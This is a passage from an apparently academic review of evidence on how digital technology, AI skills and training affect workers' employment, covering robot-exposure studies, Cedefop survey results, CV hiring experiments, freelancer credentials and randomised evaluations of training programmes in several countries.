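| Women 20–29 | +0.13 | +0.25† |
| Women 30–49 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Women 50–59 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
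| Women 60 and over | −0.21† | −0.17† |
| Men 20–29 | +0.01 | −0.11 |
| Men 30–49 | −0.12 | −0.31† |
| Men 50–59 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Men 60 and over | +0.07 | +0.04 |

A thousand euros is about three times the average increase in ICT capital per worker over four years. A fall of 0.21 points is large for women aged 60 and over, who made up only 3.9% of employees in the average sector.

The results for women are what one would expect if digital skills mattered. ICT and robots helped younger women and harmed the oldest, particularly those in office and professional work, who had relatively weak ICT skills. Among men, however, robots reduced the share of those aged 30–49 but did not harm those over 50, who presumably also had weaker digital skills than younger colleagues. Albinowski and Lewandowski attribute this to the stronger position of long-serving employees. Robots most harmed young and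 prime-aged men in routine manual jobs, which is consistent with the German finding that newcomers to manufacturing lost out.

Digital skill therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers did not measure it in the workers they studied, and age also brings seniority, health problems and the option to retire. Their outcome is the share of older women among employees, not job loss. That share falls if employers dismiss older women, but also if older women retire earlier or firms hire many young people. For example, if a sector with 4 older women among 100 employees hires ten men in their twenties, the share falls from 4% to 3.6% without anyone leaving.

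### Training and new tasks after digitalisation

If existing staff keep up by learning, their employers must train them or give them time to practise. In the summer of 2021, for its second European skills and jobs survey, Cedefop asked 46,213 adult employees in the EU, Norway and Iceland which digital tasks they did, whether new technology had changed their work and whether they had taken training. The answers are self-reported, so a respondent may forget a short course or count a routine software update as new technology.

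*Human-centred digital transitions and skill mismatches in European workplaces* (Pouliakas and Santangelo, 2026) collects ten papers that mostly use this survey. In one of them, McGuinness and colleagues distinguished technology that took over some of a worker's tasks from technology that created new ones. People who experienced both were over 26 percentage points more likely to have taken job-related training in the previous year than people whose work was unaffected by new technology. They also had to deal with unpredictable situations more often.

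This is better evidence for learning at work than any of the robot studies, because it records the training itself. But it does not show that the training kept anyone employed, since the survey covered only people who had a job. Suppose an insurer gives ten clerks a new claims system, eight take the course, and two give up and leave. A survey of the remaining eight would show that everyone who got the new system took the training and still works there.

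Zhu and Yang used the pandemic to try to establish cause and effect. They reasoned that strict lockdowns sped up digitalisation most in occupations exposed to artificial intelligence, and compared these occupations with others in countries with stricter and looser rules. Workers affected by the change were about 40 percentage points more likely to want IT training and about 16 points more likely to want training in general. They were also about 18 points less likely to say that their job left their skills unused. But strict lockdowns also affected office occupations in other ways, such as sending staff home, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of working from home from those of new technology. The benefits went mainly to men, city dwellers, highly educated people and workers in non-routine jobs.

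Access to training also depends on the job. Leitner and Zilian found that employees in more digital jobs got more ICT training, with no clear gap by age or sex. However, workers aged 25–34 were much more likely than older colleagues to have such jobs. McGuinness and colleagues found that older, less educated and part-time workers were less likely to train in response to new technology. The two studies' findings are compatible if older workers train less mainly because they do less digital work.

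Curci and colleagues matched the survey by industry with a 2019 survey of companies. In industries where firms gave staff more opportunity to learn, fewer of the less-educated manual workers had skills that went unused. Digital technology had no direct effect on whether workers' skills matched their jobs. Because the surveys were matched by industry, the researchers could not check whether the workers who benefited were at the firms that offered the learning.

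Firms that adopt new technology may also be hard to get into. Lima and Korkut used the survey to examine where employees had been before they took their current job. People coming from education could get into firms that were adopting technology or reorganising, and training at these firms helped them do so. People coming from unemployment faced greater barriers, and training did not help them in the same way. This fits the signalling interpretation, in which a spell of unemployment puts employers off. It would also fit if jobless applicants had weaker skills, which the survey cannot rule out because it asked about people's skills in their current jobs, not when they applied.

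Bertoni and colleagues report that about 13% of workers in the survey had a substantial gap between their digital skills and what their job required. People who feared that technology would automate part of their work took more digital training than those who did not. Comparing trained and untrained workers will understate the benefit of training if the most threatened workers train the most, and overstate it if managers send their best people on courses.

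### Broad and narrow sets of skills

European studies of technology adoption do not record each worker's skills, but one American study does. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany, August 2026) measured the skills of 2.4 million American workers between 2020 and 2022, using what they listed on LinkedIn, and followed their careers from 2023 to 2025.

The researchers grouped 16,753 skills into 12 fields, according to which skills tended to appear on the same profiles. A worker's diversity score is

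diversity = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

where p is the share of the worker's skills in each field and the sum runs over all fields. The result is roughly the number of fields that the worker covers evenly. Someone with five skills in software and five in finance scores 2. Someone with nine in software and one in finance scores about 1.4. The researchers also scored specialisation, which is higher for people who list more advanced skills that build on others.

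More specialised workers tended to be in better-paid occupations. Workers with more diverse skills added more new skills, changed roles more often, and more often moved into occupations less exposed to AI. Carpanelli and colleagues also compared each worker's skill diversity with the highest diversity among equally specialised workers. Those closest to that maximum were the most likely to pick up new skills, including AI skills, and were more likely to be promoted than equally specialised workers with a narrower range. A bookkeeper who also knows databases and some marketing would be an example of a specialised worker with diverse skills.

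Carpanelli and colleagues call this resilience, meaning keeping one's position in the labour market and adapting through learning and moving between jobs. They did not examine layoffs or how quickly jobless people found work. They measured pay as the typical pay for a worker's occupation, not the worker's own pay. The skills include leadership and customer service as well as programming, so the study is about breadth of skills, not digital skills specifically. LinkedIn users are also more highly skilled and more comfortable online than most workers.

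The results are associations, and several explanations for the European findings could also apply here. Curious people may both learn more fields and change jobs more often. A varied skill set may make workers more useful, because they can take on whatever tasks remain when software changes the job. It may also work as a signal, since recruiters can read the same list of skills that the researchers counted. A longer and more varied list could bring more offers even if the worker rarely uses many of the skills on it.

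## Experiments with employers

A skill listed on a CV or online profile can help someone get a job only if employers react to it. Researchers run hiring experiments to find out whether they do.

### Changing one line on a CV

In these experiments, the researcher randomly chooses which applications include a line about computer skills and changes nothing else. With enough applications, the two groups are alike in everything else, so any difference in employers' responses comes from the line. If the applicants are invented, they have no real talent for employers to respond to, so the line can affect responses only by changing what employers expect.

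This rules out selection, but it does not show whether employers read the line as evidence of the skill itself or of diligence.

Researchers use three main designs:

| Design | What the employer sees | What the researcher records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applications | A real jobseeker's application, with or without the certificate | Invitations to interviews | Few people take part, and each firm sees only one version |
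| Fictitious applications | An invented applicant whom the employer believes to be real | Replies and invitations | The researcher does not know who else applied |
| Rated profiles | Candidates whom the recruiter knows to be invented | A rating, or a choice between two candidates | The recruiter has nothing at stake |

Some studies of the third kind make recruiters choose one of two candidates, which exaggerates small preferences. Suppose 100 managers compare two applicants who differ only in that the first has better IT skills. If they were free to invite either, both or neither, 60 would invite both, 20 neither, 15 only the first and 5 only the second. The first applicant would get 75 invitations and the second 65, a gap of 10 points. When the managers have to choose, the IT skills can tip the decision for the 80 who see little difference, and perhaps 56 of them pick the first applicant.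 The first applicant is then chosen 71 times and the second 29, a gap of 42 points. Such studies are good for comparing the value of different lines on a CV, but they don't predict how many more invitations an applicant will get.

### Recruiters in Germany, Italy and the UK

Zamberlan, Tomelleri and colleagues (2024), in *Digital economy, technological competencies and the job matching process*, surveyed about 700 recruiters in each of these countries. Each recruiter read six short descriptions of invented candidates and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to hire each one. A typical candidate was a 35-year-old woman with a school diploma in accountancy, applying for a bookkeeping job with a good reference from her last employer. The researchers varied the candidate's sex, age, education, past unemployment and digital skills. The jobs were bookkeeper, technician, engineer and manager.

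Candidates with basic skills could use email, the internet and simple databases. Those with intermediate skills had done some programming and could use technical software, such as software for designing machine parts. Advanced candidates were expert programmers who could also handle cloud computing and very large datasets. The table shows how many points each attribute added to the rating, compared with basic skills in the first two columns and with a secondary school diploma in the third.

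| Country | Intermediate skills | Advanced skills | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| Germany | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Italy | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| All three | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

The overall results are increases of 0.27 and 0.71 points on a ten-point scale of how recruiters say they would act, which Zamberlan and colleagues describe as increases of 2.7% and 7.1% in the probability of being hired. A candidate whose rating rises from 6 to 6.7 might move from second place to first and get the job, or from fifth to fourth and still not be hired.

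The researchers expected the British results to stand out. They thought British schooling was too general to give employers much information about what someone can do, whereas a German vocational qualification describes this quite precisely. This fits the signalling interpretation, because one line on a CV should matter more when the rest of the CV is less informative. But the UK also has more flexible employment rules and a larger digital service sector, and three countries are too few to separate these explanations.

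For bookkeepers and technicians, intermediate skills made almost no difference in Germany and Italy (0.07 and 0.05 points). The description of those skills was the same for every job and included software for designing machine parts, which a bookkeeper has little use for. In Italy, graduates who applied for these jobs scored 0.41 points lower with intermediate skills than with basic ones. Perhaps recruiters expected them to leave soon for a better job.

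Every candidate in the experiment could at least use email and a simple database. The results therefore show how much recruiters value specialised skills, but not whether a beginners' course would help someone who has never used a computer at work.

### Skills that employers take for granted

Piopiunik, Schwerdt and colleagues, in *Skills, signals, and employability*, asked 579 German personnel managers to choose between pairs of invented CVs in August 2016. About half saw 17-year-old school leavers applying for apprenticeships, and the rest saw business graduates applying for trainee posts. The researchers varied grades, languages, sports, volunteering and whether the CV listed extended IT skills.

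For the school leavers, extended IT skills raised the chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points. A school average one whole grade better raised it by 22 points, and volunteering, such as helping in a youth group, raised it by 37. For the business graduates, IT skills made no detectable difference (−3 points, with a standard error of 6). Piopiunik and colleagues suggest that firms expect graduates to have decent IT skills anyway. Richiardi and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why digital skills seemed to matter less for highly educated people.

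If this is right, the value of a line on a CV depends on what the employer would have assumed without it. IT skills helped female school leavers by 22 points and male ones by 13, and the researchers suggest this may be because managers already assume that boys are good with computers. But each estimate has a standard error of 9 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### The Zurich computer course

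Employers' assumptions can also make a certificate a disadvantage. In the winter of 1999–2000, Falk, Lalive and Zweimüller recruited ten unemployed people who were taking basic computer courses in Zurich (*The success of job applications*, 2005). (Falk is not the Falck of the telephone network study.) The courses were part of Swiss policy for getting jobless people back into work. They lasted two to three weeks, taught simple word processing or spreadsheets, and ended with a certificate.

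Swiss employers expect copies of diplomas and references, so the researchers used real course participants rather than invented applicants. They looked for suitable vacancies, prepared applications for each participant and had the participant sign them. They sent 95 applications before the courses ended. About three weeks later they sent 96 to other firms, this time with the certificate enclosed and mentioned in the cover letter. Because the researchers chose the vacancies, changes in how actively participants applied after the course cannot explain the results.

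Applications without the certificate led to invitations in 17.8% of cases (17 invitations), compared with 11.4% for those with it (11 invitations). However, participants' shares of the applications differed between the two rounds. For one participant, who received 13 of the 28 invitations, the researchers sent 15 applications before the course but only 7 after it. For another, whom no firm ever invited, they sent 7 before and 22 after. If each participant had kept their pre-course invitation rate, the second round would have brought about 11 invitations, which matches the actual number.

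Falk and colleagues estimate the certificate's effect at −3.3 percentage points (standard error 4.7), after controlling for the person and the type of vacancy. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 6.

For jobs whose advertisements did not ask for computer skills, the certificate raised the chance of an invitation by 4.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. For jobs that did ask for them, the effect was 19.5 points lower, so the certificate reduced the chance of an invitation by about 15 points.

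Falk and colleagues explain this by arguing that a certificate for a basic course shows that the applicant has learned something, but also that she needed a beginners' course and so probably has no experience of working with computers. Suppose a recruiter values a fluent computer user at 10, a beginner at 5 and a non-user at 0. If an applicant for an office job does not mention computers, he guesses that there is a 60% chance that she is fluent, a 10% chance that she is a beginner and a 30% chance that she is a non-user, so her expected value to him is 6.5. If she encloses a recent certificate for a beginners' course, he knows that she is a beginner and values her at 5. Even if the course raised her value from 0 to 5, mentioning it could lose her the interview.

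The study cannot test another possible explanation. The courses came from the three leading providers of official programmes for unemployed people in Zurich, and some employers may have recognised the names. The certificate could then have put them off the way the wage vouchers did in Dayton.

The sample is too small for firm conclusions either way. Five of the ten participants never received an invitation, so the results depend entirely on the other five. Given the margin of error, the 19.5-point difference could be anywhere from about 1 point to 38. Reliably detecting even a fall from 17.8% to 11.4% would have required around 950 applications, five times as many as the researchers sent. The argument about beginners' certificates is plausible, and Piopiunik and colleagues' results for graduates support the idea behind it, but the Zurich study alone is not enough to establish that such certificates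 do harm.

### Certified training for French school dropouts

A much larger French experiment found that certificates can help. For *The Difficult School-To-Work Transition of High School Dropouts*, Cahuc, Carcillo and Minea (2017) sent 5,388 fictitious applications to real vacancies for gardeners and receptionists in 2016. The applicants were 24-year-old men who had left school without a diploma. Some had been mostly unemployed since then. Others had worked for three years, and some of these had also gained a basic vocational qualification in the trade.

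Employers replied positively to about 7% of applicants with no work experience. Three years of work without a qualification hardly changed this rate, whether in a private firm or in the public or non-profit sector. Work with a qualification raised the rate by 3.4 percentage points compared with that of unemployed applicants.

The benefit depended on local unemployment. The qualification added 7.4 points in the fifth of vacancies with the lowest local unemployment, but 1.2 points in the fifth with the highest, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cahuc and colleagues suggest that where many people are looking for work, employers can choose candidates with better qualifications, so the lowest qualification does not help much.

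Employers also seem to have considered how an applicant earned the qualification. It was worth about 5 points if he earned it in a subsidised job outside the private sector, where the state monitored the training, and almost nothing if he earned it in an ordinary job at a large store. The researchers think employers doubted that anyone could learn much gardening while looking after a store's green spaces.

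The French certificates were not digital, and they came from more substantial courses than the two or three weeks in Zurich. A receptionist's qualification covers the whole job the applicant wants, whereas a certificate in basic word processing covers a small part of it, which most other applicants can probably do already. This difference may matter more than whether the subject is digital.

Brouard, Oberti and Rathelot (2026) have registered a trial, *The Role of Information about Worker Skills in Hiring Decisions*, that should give better evidence on how competition between applicants changes the effect of certificates. They plan to have recruiters rate invented CVs with and without skill certificates, while randomly varying the quality of the other applicants. They will also ask recruiters how productive they expect each candidate to be, which most hiring experiments leave out.

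### AI skills

The newest experiments test whether employers respond to skills in using artificial intelligence (AI). *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all of them in the UK and the US, compared pairs of invented CVs for office assistants, graphic designers and software engineers in August and September 2025. One of the CVs did not mention AI, listed AI skills without proof, or listed a certificate from the online learning platform LinkedIn Learning, a technology company or a university. The skills suited the job, so office assistants, for example, could use AI for scheduling and writing routine reports.

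Recruiters had to pick one CV from each pair, so a candidate with no advantage would be picked half the time. AI skills raised that share by about 8 to 15 percentage points. The effect was largest for software engineers and smallest for graphic designers, for whom merely listing AI skills made almost no difference. Among recruiters for design jobs, 44% expressed negative views of AI skills, compared with 22% of those hiring software engineers.

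AI skills also made up for some disadvantages. A candidate of about 60 without AI skills won 30–38% of the comparisons with a 32-year-old, depending on the job. With a certificate in AI, older software engineers and office assistants won close to 50%.

It is less clear whether the certificates themselves mattered. The table shows the odds ratios for being chosen, relative to having no AI skills, among candidates with less education than their rival.

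| How the CV showed AI skills | Software engineer | Graphic designer | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed without proof | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| LinkedIn certificate | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Company certificate | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| University certificate | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Stephany and colleagues emphasise the last figure and conclude that a university certificate can partly replace a missing degree for office assistants. But an office assistant who only listed the skills did nearly as well, and the difference between 2.5 and 2.8 is well within the margin of error. For software engineers, listing the skills without proof worked at least as well as any certificate. This is surprising under Spence's theory, because anybody can claim a skill without spending time or money. One possible reason is that the CVs without certificates also mentioned AI in the descriptions of past jobs. Recruiters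 may find using a tool at work more convincing than passing a course on it.

Applications to real British employers have given mixed results. In a study whose abstract appears in the conference programme of SIOE (2025), an economics society, researchers answered 1,185 advertisements for entry-level jobs with CVs that randomly included or left out AI skills. They found no evidence that AI skills led to more interviews overall, although employers in engineering and marketing showed more interest. However, the trade news site Higher Ed Dive reports that in an experiment by the economist Nick Drydakis, invented graduates who had studied a module on AI in business were far more likely to be invited to interview and received higher wage offers.

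These two studies may not conflict. A university module takes months and can feature prominently in a cover letter, whereas a few AI tools in a list of skills are easy to overlook or invent. The survey by Stephany and colleagues probably overstates the effect in real hiring, because its recruiters compared two CVs side by side and an AI skill was often the main difference between them. A recruiter with 150 applications for one vacancy may not notice an AI skill listed on a CV.

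### Skill tests for freelancers

Applicants in these experiments receive no pay, so the experiments cannot show what a credential is worth once someone has work. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's study of freelancers can show this, but it is not an experiment because the freelancers chose when to take a test. The study covers 46,791 people over nine years and compares each freelancer's results in the two weeks before earning a credential with those in the two weeks after.

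Comparing the same freelancer before and after a test matters because the people who took tests were apparently those who found it hardest to convince clients. When Kässi and Lehdonvirta compared different freelancers, each additional credential went with projects worth about 1% less. When they compared the same person before and after the test, projects were worth almost 10% more with the credential. Selection therefore led the first comparison to understate the benefit of credentials, whereas it probably led the French wage studies to overstate the benefit of computers.

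The researchers attribute the gain to signalling, partly because so little time passed between the two measurements. If a credential reduces clients' doubts, it should matter less for freelancers whose past work clients can already check. The gain was up to one and a half times the average for freelancers with one completed project, and it shrank as they completed more. It also shrank with each further credential, and after the twelfth it was indistinguishable from zero. Freelancers earned more from projects that looked much like their earlier ones, so the gain did not come simply from moving to harder work.

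Some doubt remains, because a freelancer who decides to take the work more seriously may sit a test and negotiate harder in the same week. Two checks make this explanation less likely. The results hardly changed when the researchers excluded the seven days before and after each test, and the gain disappeared when they reran the analysis as if each test had taken place a year later.

Their results also bear on whether clients read a Java certificate as evidence of Java skills or of diligence. Credentials generally brought more projects in the same field and few or no extra projects in other fields. For example, a design test helped designers get design work, which suggests that clients cared about the particular skill. However, technology credentials raised pay per project at least as much outside technology as within it. Clients may therefore treat the credential as evidence of both skill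 and diligence.

Clients could see how a freelancer ranked among everyone who had taken the test, and freelancers could hide a poor result. The benefits went mainly to those with the best scores, who would probably have gained much less from a test that nearly everyone passes and that shows no score.

The results are discouraging for people looking for their first job. A freelancer would need about 63 credentials to win one more project within two weeks. The effect was also very small for newcomers without any work history. Kässi and Lehdonvirta suspect that clients want to know whether a stranger answers messages and delivers on time, which a multiple-choice test about Java doesn't show. Credentials mainly helped freelancers who had already found a few clients but did not yet have a long record.

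This is a problem for the simplest signalling account of why digital skills help people into work. If credentials worked mainly by helping people get hired for the first time, they should have brought newcomers more projects. But a freelancing platform is not a typical labour market, because hiring someone for a small project costs little and clients can read reviews from earlier ones. An employer offering a permanent contract with only a CV to go on may give a certificate more weight.

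### Skills on online profiles

Many more people list skills than take tests. Using LinkedIn data, the OECD found that among users who had already listed at least one skill, the probability of adding more rose from 1.5% in 2018 to 3.2% in 2023. Young professionals listed more digital skills, while people in mid-career were more likely to list knowledge of their industry. People listed fewer skills in Japan and Korea, where employers rely more on formal qualifications and seniority.

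The OECD concludes that showing skills in this way can reduce employment gaps. The profiles alone cannot establish that, because they show only a correlation. People are likely to update their profiles when they lose a job, but also when they find one and want to list what it involves. Those who keep their profiles up to date may also look for work more actively.

The OECD also expects that employers will increasingly assume that everyone has ordinary technical skills. People would then have less reason to list these skills but would suffer more from lacking them. This matches the German experiment, in which IT skills no longer helped graduates. A certificate could therefore lose value while the skill it describes becomes more important. For instance, a warehouse that plans all its shifts in an app may never ask applicants to prove that they can use a phone, but still reject those who cannot.

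### Whether employers judge correctly

All these experiments measure how employers react to information, and employers can be wrong. In the study by Stephany and colleagues, recruiters who used AI daily or weekly rewarded AI skills much more than those who rarely used it. The candidates were the same, so at least some of the difference reflects the recruiters. Frequent users may better understand what the skills are worth, overrate a tool they like, or work in firms where AI is more useful.

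An invitation to interview is also only the first step in hiring. At the interview, an employer can ask an applicant how she would set up a stock spreadsheet, and her answer will outweigh the line on her CV. The French researchers also point out that their method misses the contacts and personal recommendations that people gain by working, so work without a qualification may help dropouts more than employers' replies to the invented applications suggest.

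The experiments also provide little evidence about total employment. When a recruiter has to choose one of two candidates, any gain for one is by design a loss for the other. In real vacancies, too, an applicant with a certificate may take an interview that someone else would have had. Kässi and Lehdonvirta could not rule out that clients shifted work from freelancers without credentials to those with them, although they thought it unlikely because the number of projects hardly changed.

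Most importantly for the question of job loss, an invented applicant never starts work, so nobody can observe whether the office assistant with an AI certificate would have done the job well, or whether her manager would have kept her when orders fell. To learn this, researchers have to follow real people after they are hired. Ali et al. (2026), in *AI Integration in Hiring*, have registered a trial that does some of this. They teach AI skills to a randomly chosen group of applicants before recruitment begins, and record both who does well in the selection and how they perform at work.

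## Trials and evaluations of digital training

Evaluations of training follow people for months or years, often through social security records, so they can show whether those who took a course later had jobs. Most start with unemployed people, so they provide much better evidence on job finding than on job loss.

### Comparing people with and without training

Suppose that 50 of 100 jobseekers are determined and 50 are discouraged. Without a course, 60% of the determined and 20% of the discouraged would find work within a year. Forty of the determined and 10 of the discouraged enrol in a free computer course that teaches nothing useful. A year later, 26 of the 50 participants (52%) have jobs, compared with 14 of the 50 others (28%). Comparing the two groups would suggest that the course raised employment by 24 percentage points, although it had no effect. Researchers can adjust for age or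 education, but few datasets record determination.

People on a training course have less time to look for work and may turn down jobs to finish it, an effect economists call lock-in. A study that ends with the course can therefore make a good course look harmful. Researchers should count lock-in as a drawback of training, but they need to follow people long enough to see whether later gains make up for it.

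Random assignment deals with selection here as it does in the hiring experiments. If a lottery decided who could take the course in the example, about 40% of each group would find work. Researchers compare everyone offered the course, including people who never turned up, with everyone who was not, because those who drop out are not a random group either. This gives the effect of offering the course, which is usually smaller than the effect of attending it.

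### Digital lessons for people on low incomes in Spain

*Bridging Welfare and Work* (Fawaz, Hospido and Martí Llobet, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which one group received digital lessons on top of other help. The Catholic charity Cáritas ran the trial in eleven Spanish provinces in 2023. The 2,364 participants received a minimum income benefit or were at risk of social exclusion. They were 44 years old on average, 69% were women, and 23% had a job at the start.

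The control group of 1,055 people got three short sessions of careers guidance. Another 656 people got a three-month programme of coaching, workshops on job search and soft skills, and sessions to connect them with employers. The remaining 653 got the same programme plus eight two-hour sessions on digital skills, covering email, cloud storage, job-search apps and online public services. The two programme groups differed only in those sixteen hours, so comparing them is the best way to judge the effect of the digital lessons.

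Participants rated their own ability at eight digital tasks. When the programme ended, the digital group rated itself higher than the control group on opening a cloud account (by 0.17 standard deviations), using online public services (0.13) and using job-search apps (0.12). The group without digital lessons hardly differed from the control group. Three months later, only the gain for cloud accounts was still statistically significant, at 0.10 standard deviations, and the digital group was not clearly more likely to send CVs online. If these self-ratings are roughly right, most of what people learned faded within three months.

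The table gives each programme's effect on employment, measured from social security records, in percentage points relative to the control group. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Outcome and date | Control group | Programme without digital lessons | Programme with digital lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work, last month of the programme | 27.7% | −0.8 (1.6) | −0.3 (1.7) |
| In work, two to three months later | 29.1% | −0.6 (1.8) | +1.5 (1.9) |
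| In work, five to seven months later | 25.2% | +1.9 (2.3) | +1.6 (2.3) |
| Full-time work, last month of the programme | 6.4% | −0.3 (1.1) | +1.4 (1.1) |
| Full-time work, two to three months later | 7.3% | +0.6 (1.3) | +3.7 (1.4) |
| Full-time work, five to seven months later | 6.7% | +1.3 (1.5) | −0.1 (1.5) |

Neither programme had a statistically significant effect on whether people were in work. For the digital group, the last estimate is compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 6. Full-time work rose by 3.7 points in the digital group at the second measurement, but the gain had disappeared by the third. The third measurement covers only 1,501 people because it excludes those who joined in the final wave.

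The rise in full-time work may be due to chance. Fawaz and colleagues estimated effects on eight employment outcomes for two groups at three dates. Of these 48 estimates, two or three would probably be significant at the 5% level even if neither programme had any effect. After half a year, the digital group did about as well as the group without digital lessons, and none of its gains over the control group was statistically significant, although Fawaz and colleagues write that positive effects had emerged by then, especially in the digital group.

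In the follow-up surveys, which about a fifth of participants did not answer, employment in the group without digital lessons was about 6 percentage points below the control group's after three months. The researchers suggest that people may have left bad jobs to look for better ones. The social security records show no such gap.

The trial provides little evidence about the value of digital skills themselves, because the lessons were short and their effects mostly faded. But it suggests that adding sixteen hours of basic instruction to a job-search programme will not raise employment much within six months.

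### Longer courses in Trento

*Skills training programmes for unemployed workers in mature economies* (Bazzoli, De Fraja and colleagues, 2023) evaluated much longer courses in the Italian province of Trento. In 2013 and 2014 the province's labour agency ran 30 courses for unemployed people, each with 400 to 450 hours of teaching and an internship. Most were general vocational courses, such as those for carpenters, sous-chefs or office clerks. Only five prepared people for technical jobs such as web or network technician, and they attracted 128 of the 1,182 applicants. The results cover all the courses together, so they provide little evidence about digital training in particular.

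Each course had 15 to 20 places, which went to the applicants with the highest scores in an entry test. Successful applicants had worked 90 days in the year before the course and rejected applicants only 56, so a simple comparison would have favoured the course. Regression discontinuity instead compares applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed a place. These two groups are probably much alike, so the course is the likely reason for any difference in their later careers.

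Few applicants score that close to the line, so the researchers also used those further away. They first checked whether the test score predicted later employment among people with similar education, work history and other traits. It did not, among either admitted or rejected applicants, which suggests that admission was almost random for people with the same background.

The outcome was the share of time people spent in work from the 12th to the 54th month after the course began. Rejected applicants worked 37% of the time. Admission raised this by 5.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The monthly results show lock-in, with people on the courses working less than rejected applicants at first. They then overtook the rejected applicants, and the estimated gain lasted into the fifth year.

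An effect of this size would be worth having, and the long follow-up makes the result more informative than most. But it does not show whether the courses protected anyone from job loss, because finding a job three months sooner adds as much to total time in work as keeping one three months longer.

### Telling Austrian jobseekers about training

When jobseekers already have a right to ask for training, researchers can randomly choose whom to encourage more easily than they can hold a lottery for the training itself. *What Prevents Job Seekers from Training?* (Lehner and Schwarz, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 11,050 unemployed people in Lower Austria in February 2021. All of them could take free courses if their caseworker agreed. A quarter received an email about the courses, and another quarter also received a voucher for up to €15,000. The voucher offered almost nothing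 they couldn't already get, but it showed how much the courses were worth. A third quarter received the email, the voucher and a list of occupations with many vacancies, and the last quarter received nothing.

The courses were general and ranged from plumbing and nursing to programming. Within a year, 11.2% of people who received nothing enrolled in one. The email raised enrolment by 2.0 percentage points and the email with the voucher by 2.4 points, each with a standard error of 0.8. Adding the list of vacancies cancelled the gain, probably because many of the jobs on it looked unattractive.

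Over three years, 79% of the people who received nothing worked for at least a day. In the two groups where enrolment rose, the share was 0.4 percentage points lower (standard error 0.9), and people worked 6 fewer days (standard error 9), against an average of 489.

This is good evidence that the messages did not change employment overall, but very weak evidence about the effect of the courses. Only about 2 in every 100 people enrolled because of a message. If the courses had raised the chance of work for those two by 20 points, the average for all 100 would have risen by just 0.4 points, too little for the study to detect. Lehner and Schwarz also estimated the effect of training on the people whom the messages persuaded. They found a gain of 0.8 points with a standard error of 41 points, so the result is consistent with almost any effect, including a large gain or a large loss.

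Among people who completed a course, those who had received the email or voucher were 6 percentage points more likely to have worked (standard error 2.3). Lehner and Schwarz take this as a sign that the messages helped the right people find the right courses. They note that the messages mainly brought in women and low earners, who usually have more trouble finding work. But the messages changed who completed a course, so this comparison is open to the selection bias that the lottery had removed.

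The researchers also matched people who had trained with similar people who had not. The trained group spent more time unemployed over the next three years, although they earned more when they worked. Lehner and Schwarz attribute the extra unemployment to lock-in, because the trainees were still in class while the labour market recovered quickly after the pandemic.

### MySkills, a test without a course

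A course usually changes both what people can do and what they can show an employer. Neither the Spanish nor the Italian evaluation varied the certificate separately from the teaching, so their results do not distinguish the effect of productive skills from the effect of signalling. In 2018, Germany's public employment agency launched MySkills, a test that came close to providing a signal without training because it documented skills people already had.

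Nivorozhkin and Promberger (2025), in *From Assessment to Employment*, describe a computer-based test that took about four hours, covered 30 occupations and was available in 12 languages. It measured occupational skills, such as those of a trained tradesperson, rather than digital skills. The agency designed it for people with experience but no recognised qualification, including many refugees. Participants received a report on their strengths and weaknesses but no formal certificate.

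The researchers studied 3,398 people whom caseworkers referred to the test in 2019, of whom 1,006 did not take it. Because people chose whether to take it, the researchers gave more weight to non-takers who resembled the takers. For example, 67% of takers and 53% of non-takers were refugees. Counting each refugee among the non-takers as about 1.26 people, and everyone else as about 0.7, gives both groups the same share of refugees. The actual weights also covered education, work history and other traits. But weighting on these records cannot balance traits they leave out, and people who sit through a four-hour test may also look harder for work.

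During the first 13 months, employment among people who took the training was up to 5 percentage points lower than among comparable people who did not. It was then slightly higher for two years, though the difference was often within the margin of error. In the fourth year it was up to 6 points higher, and participants worked about 20 more days. For people referred in 2018, the later gains were smaller and mostly not statistically significant, perhaps because many of them finished training just as the pandemic began.

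Test takers were more likely to attend vocational and short training courses, and their gains came years later. If the test had worked as a signal to employers, the gains should have come early, when employers knew least about the applicants. Nivorozhkin and Promberger conclude that the test mainly helped caseworkers choose suitable courses. Employers hardly knew the test, and without a formal certificate it meant little to them.

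The data also lacked individual test results, which would have allowed a much better check of the signalling interpretation. Under that interpretation, a good result should help and a poor one should hurt, so the average effect could be close to zero even if employers took the test seriously. Few participants did well enough for caseworkers to present the result as a qualification.

The agency dropped MySkills at the end of 2022 because too few people used it, it cost a lot and it seemed to add little. Caseworkers never referred more than about 5,500 people a year. Many jobseekers found the test too long, especially those with weak German or computer skills, and many were disappointed by their results. Some of the staff trained to use the test changed jobs, and the agency did not train their successors. Experienced caseworkers often preferred to send jobseekers on a trial period in a real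 job, where an employer could see what they could do.

### Retraining workers from AI-exposed jobs in the United States

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is an American study of people whose old occupations AI could affect. It uses records of 1.9 million spells of publicly funded job training from 2012 to 2024, and counts an occupation as exposed if AI could do many of its tasks. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common exposed occupations among trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. The least exposed workers were mostly manual labourers, such as movers and packagers.

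The researchers compared trainees with similar workers who had received only help with their job search. For workers from exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by about $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from courses in skills that complement AI. The telephone network study had a similar result. Training can protect a clerk's income by helping her leave an exposed occupation, even if it doesn't protect her old job.

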